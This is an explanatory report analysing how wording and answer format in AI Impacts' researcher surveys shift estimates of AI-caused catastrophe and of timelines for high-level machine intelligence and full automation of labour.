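# How question wording changes AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe, and whether this shows unformed views

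## The surveys, their questions and the meaning of an unformed view

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a recurring questionnaire in which AI researchers estimate when machines will outperform people and how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run it since 2016 with changing collaborators. In its headline result, the median researcher puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 5% or more.

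AI Impacts gives randomly chosen groups of researchers different wordings of its questions, and their answers differ. The gaps are modest for catastrophe, where the 2023 medians were either 5% or 10% depending on the version. They are large for timing, where forecasts for two descriptions of what looks like the same achievement were about seventy years apart. The researchers may have had no real estimate and produced a number because someone asked for one. But wording can also change answers for other reasons, and telling these apart requires some knowledge of who answered and exactly what they read.

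### Who answered

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first round in May and June 2016 and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had papers at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML in 2015, two of the leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey took about 12 minutes and came with a financial reward.

The second round surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organisers randomly divided these researchers between their survey and another team's, and wrote to about 4,271 of them. They received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%.

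The October 2023 round was much bigger. AI Impacts added authors from four more venues (the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research) and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, or 15%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes an earlier pilot that offered payment to one group of about a thousand people but not to another of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered everyone $50 or an equivalent charitable donation. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who has led every round, mentions a fourth round in 2024 with results still to come.

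With a response rate of 15%, the people who answered could easily differ from those who did not. For this reason, the organisers' invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their October 2025 journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the base rate. These imbalances affect how well the sample represents the field. They matter much less for a comparison between two wordings, because the wordings were assigned at random and any bias in the sample should be about equal in both groups.

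Most questions went to only 5% to 50% of respondents, which let the organisers ask more questions without making the survey longer. A question in a survey of 2,778 people might therefore have only 655 answers because most respondents never saw it, not because they declined to answer. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it. The 2022 survey assigned questions at random, except that people who had taken part in an earlier survey got the questions they had received then.

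### Four ways of asking about catastrophe

The oldest catastrophe question, called the long-run value question, depends on a definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents read that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. They then assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The best was extremely good, the middle one was roughly neutral, and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", with a milder good and a milder bad outcome in between.

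An answer to that question doesn't show what the respondent took "extremely bad" to mean. To find out, AI Impacts added more direct questions, two in 2022 and a third in 2023. All three ask what probability the respondent puts on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the wording around that phrase differs.

| Question | What is particular to it | Rounds | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 |
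|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run value | Supposes HLMI; 100% divided among five outcomes | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 559 | 2,704 |
| General | "future AI advances causing" the outcome | 2022, 2023 | 149 | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the outcome | 2022, 2023 | 162 | 661 |
| Hundred-year | The general question plus "within the next 100 years" | 2023 | not asked | 655 |

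In 2023 every respondent got the long-run value question and, near the end of the survey, one of the other three. So anyone who finished had estimated the chance of something like extinction twice, in answer to differently worded questions.

Nobody can consistently give a catastrophe within a hundred years, or one through loss of control, a higher probability than the general question, which covers both. The long-run value question is harder to compare with the general one. It is conditional on HLMI arriving, so someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive could reasonably give it the higher probability, but the general question also covers harm from AI that falls short of HLMI. The worst outcomes in the two questions also differ slightly, because "extremely bad" might include a future of great suffering in which humanity neither dies out nor loses its power.

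No round in the 2025 journal paper included a question about extinction alone and another about disempowerment alone. The 5% result covers both outcomes, though people often shorten it to "a 5% chance of extinction". Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the organisers included disempowerment to cover scenarios that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, because a number of respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments. The data cannot show whether researchers would answer differently if asked about extinction alone, although this is probably the change of wording that matters most to someone quoting the figure.

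### Two milestones and two formats for timing

The timing questions vary in two ways. The first is the milestone. Most respondents gave dates for HLMI, as defined above, but a smaller random group gave dates for the full automation of labour (FAOL). The 2023 survey had 1,714 usable answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. FAOL is the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for each occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

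FAOL should apparently come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can presumably do the bundles of tasks that make up jobs, and the FAOL definition only requires that someone could build the machines. But the FAOL group answered other questions first. They forecast the automation of four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated and estimated when that would happen, before considering all occupations together. The HLMI group wasn't asked these preliminary questions, but was told to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, an instruction the FAOL group did not receive.

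The other variation is the form of the answer. AI Impacts (2022) used these two versions of the HLMI question:

- In the fixed-probabilities format, the respondent states how many years it will take until there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing.
- In the fixed-years format, the respondent states how likely it is that HLMI exists in 10, in 20 and in 40 years.

(The last horizon was 50 years in the other timing questions. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, which the organisers kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

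In both formats, respondents give three points on one curve, the probability that HLMI has arrived by a given year. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 40 would answer 10, 20 and 40 years in the fixed-probabilities format, and 10%, 50% and 90% in the fixed-years format. Each respondent was randomly assigned one format and kept it throughout the survey. In their report on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues described the formats as logically equivalent but added that respondents did not treat them that way. The fixed-years format has produced later dates in all three rounds.

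AI Impacts used these two formats only for questions about timing. Its catastrophe questions all ask for a probability, including the one that names a period of a hundred years. It has never asked the reverse, such as how many years it will take for the risk of extinction to reach 5%. The large effect of format on the dates shows that these respondents can be sensitive to format, but not how sensitive they are when the subject is catastrophe. It is therefore not evidence that the 5% estimate would move by a similar factor.

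### Medians, means and random groups

The usual summary of answers to the catastrophe questions is the median, the middle answer when they are sorted by size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%, the median is 5% but the mean is 16%, because the one large answer raises the mean without changing the median. The general question in 2023 had a similar gap, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median is an imperfect measure of wording effects because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion may move it straight from 5% to 10% or not move it at all.

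To calculate "the median year for HLMI", the organisers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points, average the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year need not be the middle respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The published dates normally combine the two formats, which hides the effect of format.

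The comparisons are useful because respondents were randomly assigned to different versions of the question. The groups should therefore be similar in age, temperament, knowledge of AI safety and everything else, apart from chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the version must be the cause. Chance differences can be sizeable in small groups, and the 2022 groups for the general and loss-of-control questions had only about 150 people each. The 2023 groups were several times larger.

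This shows that the wording made a difference on average, but not why. It cannot show that any single researcher was inconsistent, because nobody answered the same timing question in both formats, or more than one of the three direct questions about catastrophe. It also does not extend to comparisons between the long-run value question and the others, because everyone got the long-run value question.

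### Three causes of a gap

Two groups may give clearly different answers because they took the questions to be about different events. For example, it makes sense to give a lower estimate for the next hundred years than for all time. A framing effect, strictly, is a difference caused by how a question is worded when its subject stays the same. Whether the gap between answers about HLMI and FAOL is a framing effect is disputed. Grace and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that they do not know what accounts for it. They would regard it as a framing effect insofar as the two terms refer to the same event, but they allow that participants may see the two as less closely connected, or that the different lead-in questions mattered.

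The answer format may also have influenced the numbers. A researcher can hold a fairly definite opinion and still report it differently depending on the format. Respondents shown horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years may infer that the relevant dates fall in that range. A list of five outcomes encourages respondents to give each some probability, and one who divided the 100% evenly would put 20% on "extremely bad" without having thought about extinction.

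The remaining possibility is that the respondents had no settled estimate and made one up on the spot, using whatever the question offered. This report calls that an "unformed view". A person can be uncertain and still have a formed view. Someone who has thought for years about whether AI will end in disaster and settled on 50% is as uncertain as possible, but should give the same answer under any reasonable wording. Disagreement between respondents does not show that their views are unformed either, since researchers can hold firm but incompatible opinions.

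Respondents rated how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is close to a direct measure of whether they had formed views. The second-highest answer included the description "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". In 2023, only 10.3% chose the highest answer, meant for people with a particular interest in the subject, and 7.6% chose the highest answer about the timing of HLMI. That makes unformed views plausible for a good part of the sample, though even people with their own views on a topic may not have a numerical estimate ready.

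Showing researchers their earlier answers and asking the same questions again would help separate the three causes. Researchers who had understood two questions as being about different events would stand by both answers. Those swayed by the format would notice the conflict and could say which answer was closer to what they think. Those with no settled estimate might give a different number to the same question a month later. The published comparisons between wordings include no such test. The closest is a 2022 panel, in which AI Impacts asked people who had completed the 2016 survey or a related one from 2019 the questions they had answered before. But three to six years of AI progress separate the two sets of answers, so a researcher whose number changed may have learned something in between. The causes can also act together, since a person with no estimate of their own has good reason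 to look to the format for a hint.

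## Randomised wordings of the catastrophe question

In 2023 the loss-of-control question had a median of 10%, as it did in 2022, and the other three catastrophe questions each had a median of 5%. The table combines the results that Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts reported for the two rounds. The standard deviation shows how widely the answers spread around their mean, in percentage points. A dash marks a figure missing from those reports.

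| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 | 47% |
| Loss-of-control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | – |
| Loss-of-control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 41% |
| Long-run value | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | – | 48% |
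| Long-run value | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – | 38% |

The 2025 journal paper describes the last column's shares for the three direct questions in two ways. Its text defines them as the respondents who gave "greater than 10%", but a chart defines them as those who gave "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because if 51% of the loss-of-control group had given more than 10%, the median would also have been more than 10%, and it was exactly 10%.

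Grace and colleagues call the answers to the direct questions "mostly consistent", which is fair if the differences between questions are compared with how much researchers disagree with each other. Kauk (2026) compares chatbots' answers with the public survey data in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and reports that the middle 90% of researchers' answers to the general question range from 0% to 70%. The 2023 means for the general and loss-of-control questions differ by 3.2 percentage points, or about 0.13 of a standard deviation.

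Some changes of wording have even less effect. One question in the same survey was how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and half of the people who were asked it saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models. Answers to the two versions differed by 0.03 of a standard deviation, which is well within chance.

### A part that scored higher than the whole

The general question covers loss of control along with other routes to catastrophe, such as someone using AI to build a weapon. Coherent answers to the loss-of-control question would therefore be no higher than answers to the general question, but the actual answers were higher in both rounds.

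If everyone in the sample would have answered both questions coherently, the group randomly assigned the loss-of-control question would have a lower mean, a lower median and a smaller share of people answering 10% or more than the other group, apart from chance differences.

For the 2023 means, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance variation) is √(23.0²/1,321 + 26.0²/661), or about 1.2 points. The observed gap of 3.2 points is 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than one time in a hundred. The shares give weaker evidence. They differ by about 4 points, or 1.7 standard errors of 2.4 points each, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in ten.

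The two measures give different results because the share depends only on whether an answer reached 10%, while the mean also depends on how far above 10% it went. In both rounds, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points for the general question and 29 points for loss of control. Much of the difference probably comes from people who gave fairly high estimates and would count towards the share under either wording.

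In 2022 the gap in the means was larger, at 4.8 points, but the groups were so small that this was only about 1.8 standard errors. AI Impacts suggested at the time that it could be noise. That was reasonable then. It is harder to believe now that the same order has come back in a much larger survey. If each round counts in proportion to its precision, the combined gap is about 3.5 points, a little over three standard errors. (This treats the two samples as independent, which is not quite true if some researchers answered in both years.)

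The gap probably also understates the effect of the wording. Coherent answers would give equal means only if respondents saw loss of control as the sole route to catastrophe, and their other answers suggest that they did not. About half of the 2023 respondents rated their concern about eleven scenarios, and 73% of them were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Fewer were that concerned about an AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. These ratings mix likelihood with severity, so they cannot be converted into probabilities. But if, for example, misuse and other routes accounted for 4 points of the general mean of 16.2%, coherent answers about loss of control would average around 12%, and the wording would have added about 7 points.

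AI Impacts' other suggested explanation was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. Most people know the story of humans losing control of their machines, whereas "future AI advances" is vague. Naming a particular cause can also raise estimates, as support theory predicts, by bringing to mind possibilities that a general description leaves out.

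Respondents may also have read the question in a way that makes their answers coherent. They were asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the catastrophe, and they could have taken the inability as given and estimated only whether it would end in disaster. That conditional probability can properly be higher than the answer to the general question. If so, the gap comes from a misunderstanding of which event was meant, and is not evidence about whether respondents had settled views. AI Impacts developed its questions partly by having test respondents talk aloud as they answered. Researchers could use the same method to find out how often people take the inability for granted.

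The reversal is also a problem for an argument in the AI Impacts FAQ. Grace reasons that if one group puts the risk at 5% or more within a hundred years, and another puts it at 5% or more from a specific cause, then researchers as a whole must put the overall risk at 5% or more. The logic is sound, but applied to the loss-of-control median it would put the overall risk at 10% or more, and the 1,321 people asked directly about the overall risk gave a median of 5%. An answer to a narrow question is a reliable minimum for the broad one only if the narrower wording hasn't itself raised the number. The 5% figure doesn't depend on this inference, because it is the median answer to the general question.

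### The hundred-year limit

Answers were lower when the question included "within the next 100 years", as they should be. The mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, a gap of 1.7 standard errors, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, a gap of 2.5 standard errors. The time limit probably had an effect, although the evidence is moderate.

It is hard to judge whether the answers fell by enough. Taken at face value, the means place almost nine-tenths of the risk in the next 100 years. That makes sense for someone who expects machines to outperform people within a few decades and thinks the danger would come soon after. It makes less sense for someone who shares the survey's much later forecast for the full automation of labour, which reaches a 50% chance only in 2116. If catastrophe could come only after full automation, much of the risk would fall near the end of the 100 years or later.

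Or respondents may have paid little attention to the time limit. Randomly assigning limits of 20, 50 and 100 years would help test this, because people with definite expectations about the future should give noticeably lower estimates for the shorter periods.

Of the three direct questions, the hundred-year and loss-of-control questions have the most different answers. Their means differ by 5 points and their shares by 10, each about 3.7 standard errors. Either question could logically have the higher estimates, because the hundred-year question adds a time limit while the loss-of-control question adds a cause.

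### Why the median doubled

The median is 10% for one wording and 5% for another, but the means differ by only a fifth. People like round numbers, so many answers are at 5% and 10% and few are in between. A small shift in answers can therefore move the median from one to the other.

A median can double when only a few people change their answers. Suppose 100 researchers answer the general question, 47 of them give 10% or more, and the median is 5%. If four of the people who said 5% say 10% instead, 51 answers are 10% or more and the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.2 percentage points. The real difference between the wordings was larger than this, as the means show.

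Many of the published answers are close to 5%. On the long-run value question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so one in five gave an answer of at least 5% but less than 10%, presumably exactly 5% in most cases. For the three direct questions taken together, the AI Impacts FAQ puts the 45th percentile at 5%. About 47% of the answers were 10% or more, so those answers begin at roughly the 53rd percentile. The median is therefore close to the boundary between the 5% and 10% answers, and a small shift in responses can move it from one to the other.

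In other comparisons, the same clustering keeps the median at 5% despite real differences in the answers. The hundred-year limit reduced the share of answers at 10% or more by 6 points, a bigger change than the 4-point difference between the general and loss-of-control questions. On the long-run value question, that share fell by 10 points between 2022 and 2023. The median on that question was also 5% in 2016, when the mean was 9%.

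The repeated median of 5% across survey rounds is therefore weaker evidence of stable opinion than it seems. The jump to 10% is also weak evidence of a large wording effect, for the same reason. The mean and the share of respondents who gave estimates of 10% or more are better measures of the wording's effect, though a minority with very high estimates strongly influences the mean.

### Two answers from the same people

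The medians also hide the gap between the long-run value question and the general question. Both medians were 5% in 2023, but the means were 9% and 16.2% respectively. This gap of about 7 points is larger than any gap among the three direct questions, and more than ten times the standard error of the general question's mean.

The difference cannot come from who answered, because the people who got the general question were a random subset of those who got the long-run value question. It could come from the wording or the order of the questions. Everyone saw the long-run value question early and the direct question near the end. By then, about half had rated the eleven worrying scenarios.

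The long-run value question asks respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may lower the number they give the worst one. The questions also treat HLMI differently, and this could affect the gap in either direction. The general question includes harm from less advanced AI, which could raise its estimates, but only the long-run value question assumes that HLMI arrives, which could raise the estimates there.

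None of this explains why the gap was much smaller a year earlier. In 2022 the mean was 14% for the long-run value question and 15.7% for the general question. The next year, the long-run value mean fell by 5 points and the general mean rose by half a point, although neither question's wording changed. If researchers had become less worried, both means should have fallen. The 2022 general group was small, but a 5-point fall in the general mean would still be nearly three standard errors from the observed change.

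The four venues added in the 2023 round are unlikely to explain the change in the average, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from them held similar opinions to those from the original two. A more plausible cause is the change in the order and flow of the questions, which AI Impacts lists among the differences between the rounds in its account of the 2023 survey. If what respondents read beforehand can move the average by several points, context affects their answers at least as much as the randomised wordings do. But AI Impacts did not randomise the order between the two years, so this explanation remains a guess.

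Of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, 2,704 answered the long-run value question and 2,637 answered one of the direct questions, so at least 2,563 must have answered both. The public data would allow a comparison of each person's two answers, but nobody appears to have published one. Adamczewski's reanalysis is about timing, and Kauk uses only the general question.

Such a comparison would show how individual estimates changed between the two questions. The average gap would be the same if everyone raised their estimate a little or if one respondent in seven added 50 points and the rest gave the same answer twice. A researcher who goes from 4% to 6% could be responding to the difference in definitions, but one who goes from 1% to 50% in a survey that takes about 15 minutes probably had no firm estimate or understood the two questions very differently.

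The early answers could also make the comparison among the three direct questions more precise. Some of the difference between random groups arises because one happens to contain more pessimists. Everyone had already answered the long-run value question, so an analyst could use those answers to adjust for each person's pessimism. If the correlation between people's two answers were 0.6, for example, the standard errors would shrink by a fifth. That might be enough to determine whether the loss-of-control reversal is real without another survey.

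### Extinction and disempowerment in one number

The three direct questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment, so an answer of 10% could mean 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. The questions also leave unclear what counts as disempowerment. One respondent may picture a few survivors ruled by machines, while another pictures a comfortable population that no longer makes any important decisions.

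*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, leaves out disempowerment and gives the hundred-year result as "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The number is correct, but nobody in the survey estimated the risk of extinction alone.

The long-run value question cannot fill the gap either. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out that it does not ask about extinction specifically, although extinction is its example of an extremely bad outcome. Grace and colleagues observe that its answers are close to those of the direct questions, and think this might mean that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people had in mind were extinction or severe disempowerment. The medians do match, but they might match anyway because so many people answer 5%. The means are far apart, and the long-run value question has the lower one. Its mean should be higher if "extremely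 bad" covers everything in the direct questions and perhaps more. Even if the argument worked, it would not separate extinction from disempowerment.

For estimates of extinction alone, Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Karger and colleagues, in which participants estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts, 4.75% among general experts on existential risk, and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. The 3% is lower than the survey's hundred-year median of 5%, but the difference could come from the different participants, the shorter period, or the uncertainty in the AI experts' median, which had a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 10%. The two medians therefore don't show that three-fifths of the risk is extinction.

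A proper test would randomly assign researchers to three groups and ask one about extinction, one about permanent disempowerment without extinction, and one about either outcome. The first two outcomes exclude each other and together make up the third, so the first two groups' means should add up to the third group's mean. If they did, the survey would give a usable split between extinction and disempowerment. If they added up to much more, that would be evidence that the separate wordings raise the estimates, as the loss-of-control wording seems to. Groups of about 650, like the smaller ones in 2023, would be large enough. With a standard deviation of 23 points, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.4 points between the sum of the first two means and the third mean.

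Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately might change researchers' estimates as well as divide them. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace suggests that "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does. They may think of engineered diseases or autonomous weapons when they read "extinction", and of companies and governments gradually handing over decisions when they read "disempowerment". The survey's phrase puts extinction first, and it is unclear how many respondents gave the second half much thought. Asking each person for the combined probability and then for the part due to extinction would show how they divide it, but only randomising the wording could show how the words themselves change the estimate.

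### The 2024 round

A third set of answers to the general and loss-of-control questions probably exists, since AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and has kept its questions almost the same. Grace said in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in reply to a forum post by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and the FAQ still listed them as coming soon that October. The results do not appear to have been published as of early December 2026, and Kauk's paper from that November relies on the 2023 data. When they are published, the loss-of-control question is the one to check first, because a third reversal would make chance a very unlikely explanation.

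## Randomised formats of the questions about timing

In the 2023 survey, the answer format alone doubled the forecast time until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues report that the 837 people given the fixed-years format forecast, in aggregate, a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, while the 875 given the fixed-probabilities format forecast the same chance within 17 years. Both groups read the same definition of HLMI, so this is a framing effect in the strict sense.

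The gap was also 17 years in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), which gives 46 years for the fixed-years format and 29 for the fixed-probabilities format. For 2016, Grace and colleagues show the two forecasts only as curves on a chart, but they estimate the effect of the format with a regression. With region, gender, citations and seniority held constant, people given the fixed-probabilities format put HLMI about 29% closer, though this was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The difference by place of study was much larger, with researchers who had undergraduate degrees from North America putting HLMI nearly three times as far away as those with degrees from Asia.

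*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, counts framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. These effects are a serious problem for anyone who wants a date, but they do much less harm to comparisons between survey rounds. Whatever the researchers' answers were based on, the expected wait fell by 12 years in both formats between 2022 and 2023, a year of rapid AI progress.

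### The answers before any curve fitting

The published dates come out of a statistical procedure, which could in principle have created the gap. The raw answers show that it didn't. These are the median answers about HLMI, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and from Adamczewski for 2023:

| Round | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years |
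|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% |
| 2023 | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% |

In 2023, the median answer reached 50% at 20 years in one format and at 40 years in the other. In 2016, one group put the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years at 50%, and the other put it at only 30%.

AI Impacts found the same effect for most tasks and occupations in 2016, not only for HLMI, and had already seen it when testing the questions on paid online workers. Adamczewski gives a 2023 example, the job of retail salesperson. The median answer in the fixed-years group was a 50% chance of automating the job within 20 years, but about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 50% within that time.

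The size of the effect varies a great deal, however. In 2016, both formats produced an estimate of a 50% chance that truck driving would be automated within 10 years. For the job of AI researcher, the median chance of automation within 50 years was 50% in one group and 10% in the other. So the formats agreed best on the job that respondents thought was closest to automation, at least for the 50% date. People may have firmer views about the near future. But the fixed-years format also stops at 50 years, so someone who expects a milestone later than that can only show it by giving low percentages.

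### From three answers to one date

In the gamma curve that the organisers fit to each person's three points, the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each respondent, a computer finds the k and θ that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities. If three respondents' curves were at 90%, 45% and 15% in some year, their average would be 50%, and that year would be the published date for a 50% chance.

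The combined result for 2023 is 24 years, slightly less than the midpoint of 17 and 34, because the method averages probabilities rather than years.

In 2023, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fits these answers closely. The curve gives probabilities of about 24%, 50% and 81% at 10, 20 and 40 years, so a hypothetical researcher who gave the median answers in the first format should give these probabilities in the fixed-years format. The actual medians in that format were 10%, 30% and 50%.

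Suppose the invented researcher answers 10%, 30% and 50%. The best gamma curve reaches 50% after just under 40 years and 90% after about 110. The lognormal curve, another common choice, fits the three answers at least as well and also reaches 50% after just under 40 years, but it takes about 170 years to reach 90%. The choice of curve hardly matters within the 40 years the question covers, but the researcher gave no answers beyond that, so any later estimate depends on the curve. The fixed-probabilities format asks directly when the probability reaches 90%, and the same researcher's answer there was 50 years.

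The choice of curve matters most for the full automation of labour. In the fixed-years format, the 2023 median estimates were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve fitted to these answers reaches 50% after about 160 years and a lognormal curve after about 230, though both come within a percentage point of all three.

### Why the two formats might disagree

The difference between the two formats can't be mainly due to people treating the listed dates as hints about when HLMI is likely to come. Such hints should pull answers towards the range of 10 to 40 years. In 2016 the median in the fixed-probabilities format was already 40 years, at the far end of that range, yet people who saw the list gave later forecasts. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities median was 20 years, the middle date on the list, yet the median among people who saw the list was 40 years.

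Misreading probably plays some part. In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell as the period grew longer, which is impossible. They removed another 117 answers that added up to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere and were apparently dividing 100% among the three dates. Only the fixed-years format allows this mistake. If half of the 2,752 people in this part of the survey saw that format, about 15% of them gave at least one impossible set of answers.

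Some people who made the same mistake would not have been caught. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first 10 years, 30% in the next 10 and 50% in the 20 after that might enter those three numbers. Because they rise, they look valid, and the procedure would treat them as a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, when the person meant within 20. It is unknown how many such answers remain, but the data are public, so anyone could count the sets that add up to 100%.

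The fixed-probabilities format has its own bias, because it assumes that the chance of HLMI will eventually reach 90%. Respondents could write "never", which the organisers recorded as 100,000,000 years, but very few did. Adamczewski gives a mean of 457,000 years for the 90% date, which is what four such answers among 875 would produce. It is hard to believe that only four people doubted that HLMI would ever become 90% likely, so the format may have led others who doubted it to name a year anyway.

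Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The effect does not appear in every survey. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked researchers and the public about that subject and found no significant difference between the formats.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski found most of the fits to the 2023 answers acceptable but more than 15% extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared-error method penalises a miss of 10 percentage points equally at every probability, although moving from 90% to near-certainty is a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 60%.

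Adamczewski refitted the answers with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and also tried other standard curves and another measure of error. The combined forecast barely changed. The gamma distribution therefore does not cause the framing effects, although it misrepresents some individuals' answers.

The method of combining the curves matters more. Adamczewski takes the median probability in each year instead of the mean, though with very low confidence that this is an improvement. The median starts lower and later overtakes the mean, so it gives a more confident forecast. The two differ most for FAOL, where opinion is polarised. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents' curves are near zero and many others are near 100%. The published even-chance date of 2116 thus results mainly from averaging two opposed groups, and few respondents would recognise it as their own view.

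The reanalysis treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, with equal weight for each. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski argues that readers will remember a single number anyway, and that separate results let them pick the one they like. Among 20 articles citing the survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

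The objection to pooling is that the resulting date may describe nobody's opinion, and that if one group misunderstood its question, the mistake affects the headline date. Adamczewski grants that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" because of the framing effects. The reply is that the official results already pool the two formats, so anyone who objects to pooling should object to the 2047 date too. That is a fair point about consistency, but it could equally be a reason to publish four dates instead of one.

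### Every task against every occupation

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is the largest effect in the survey. Grace and colleagues give these dates:

| Round | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

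In 2023, the forecasts put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 24 years away and an even chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) 93 years away. The second figure is almost four times the first, whereas the two answer formats differed by a factor of two. The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appears within each format. In the fixed-probabilities format, the 2023 medians were 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. In the fixed-years format, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL in 2023, and 10% and 0.01% in 2016.

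Researchers expected even single jobs to be automated later than HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the median researcher gave AI research an even chance of being automated within 50 years, 10 years later than the forecast for HLMI. In 2023 the combined forecasts again put HLMI before the automation of AI researchers' and surgeons' jobs.

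As a third approach, the organisers asked respondents how far their own research area had progressed towards human-level performance, and over how many years. Projecting the same pace forward gave a median of 19 years in 2023, close to the estimate for HLMI. This only weakly supports the earlier date, since nobody knows what share of research areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

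Respondents may see an occupation as more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest, from their experience of testing the questions, that respondents may include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last automated are evidence against this, since the largest group was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. Coordination, judgement and responsibility could still make an occupation seem harder to automate than its individual tasks, and the late dates given for automating AI researchers' jobs fit that explanation.

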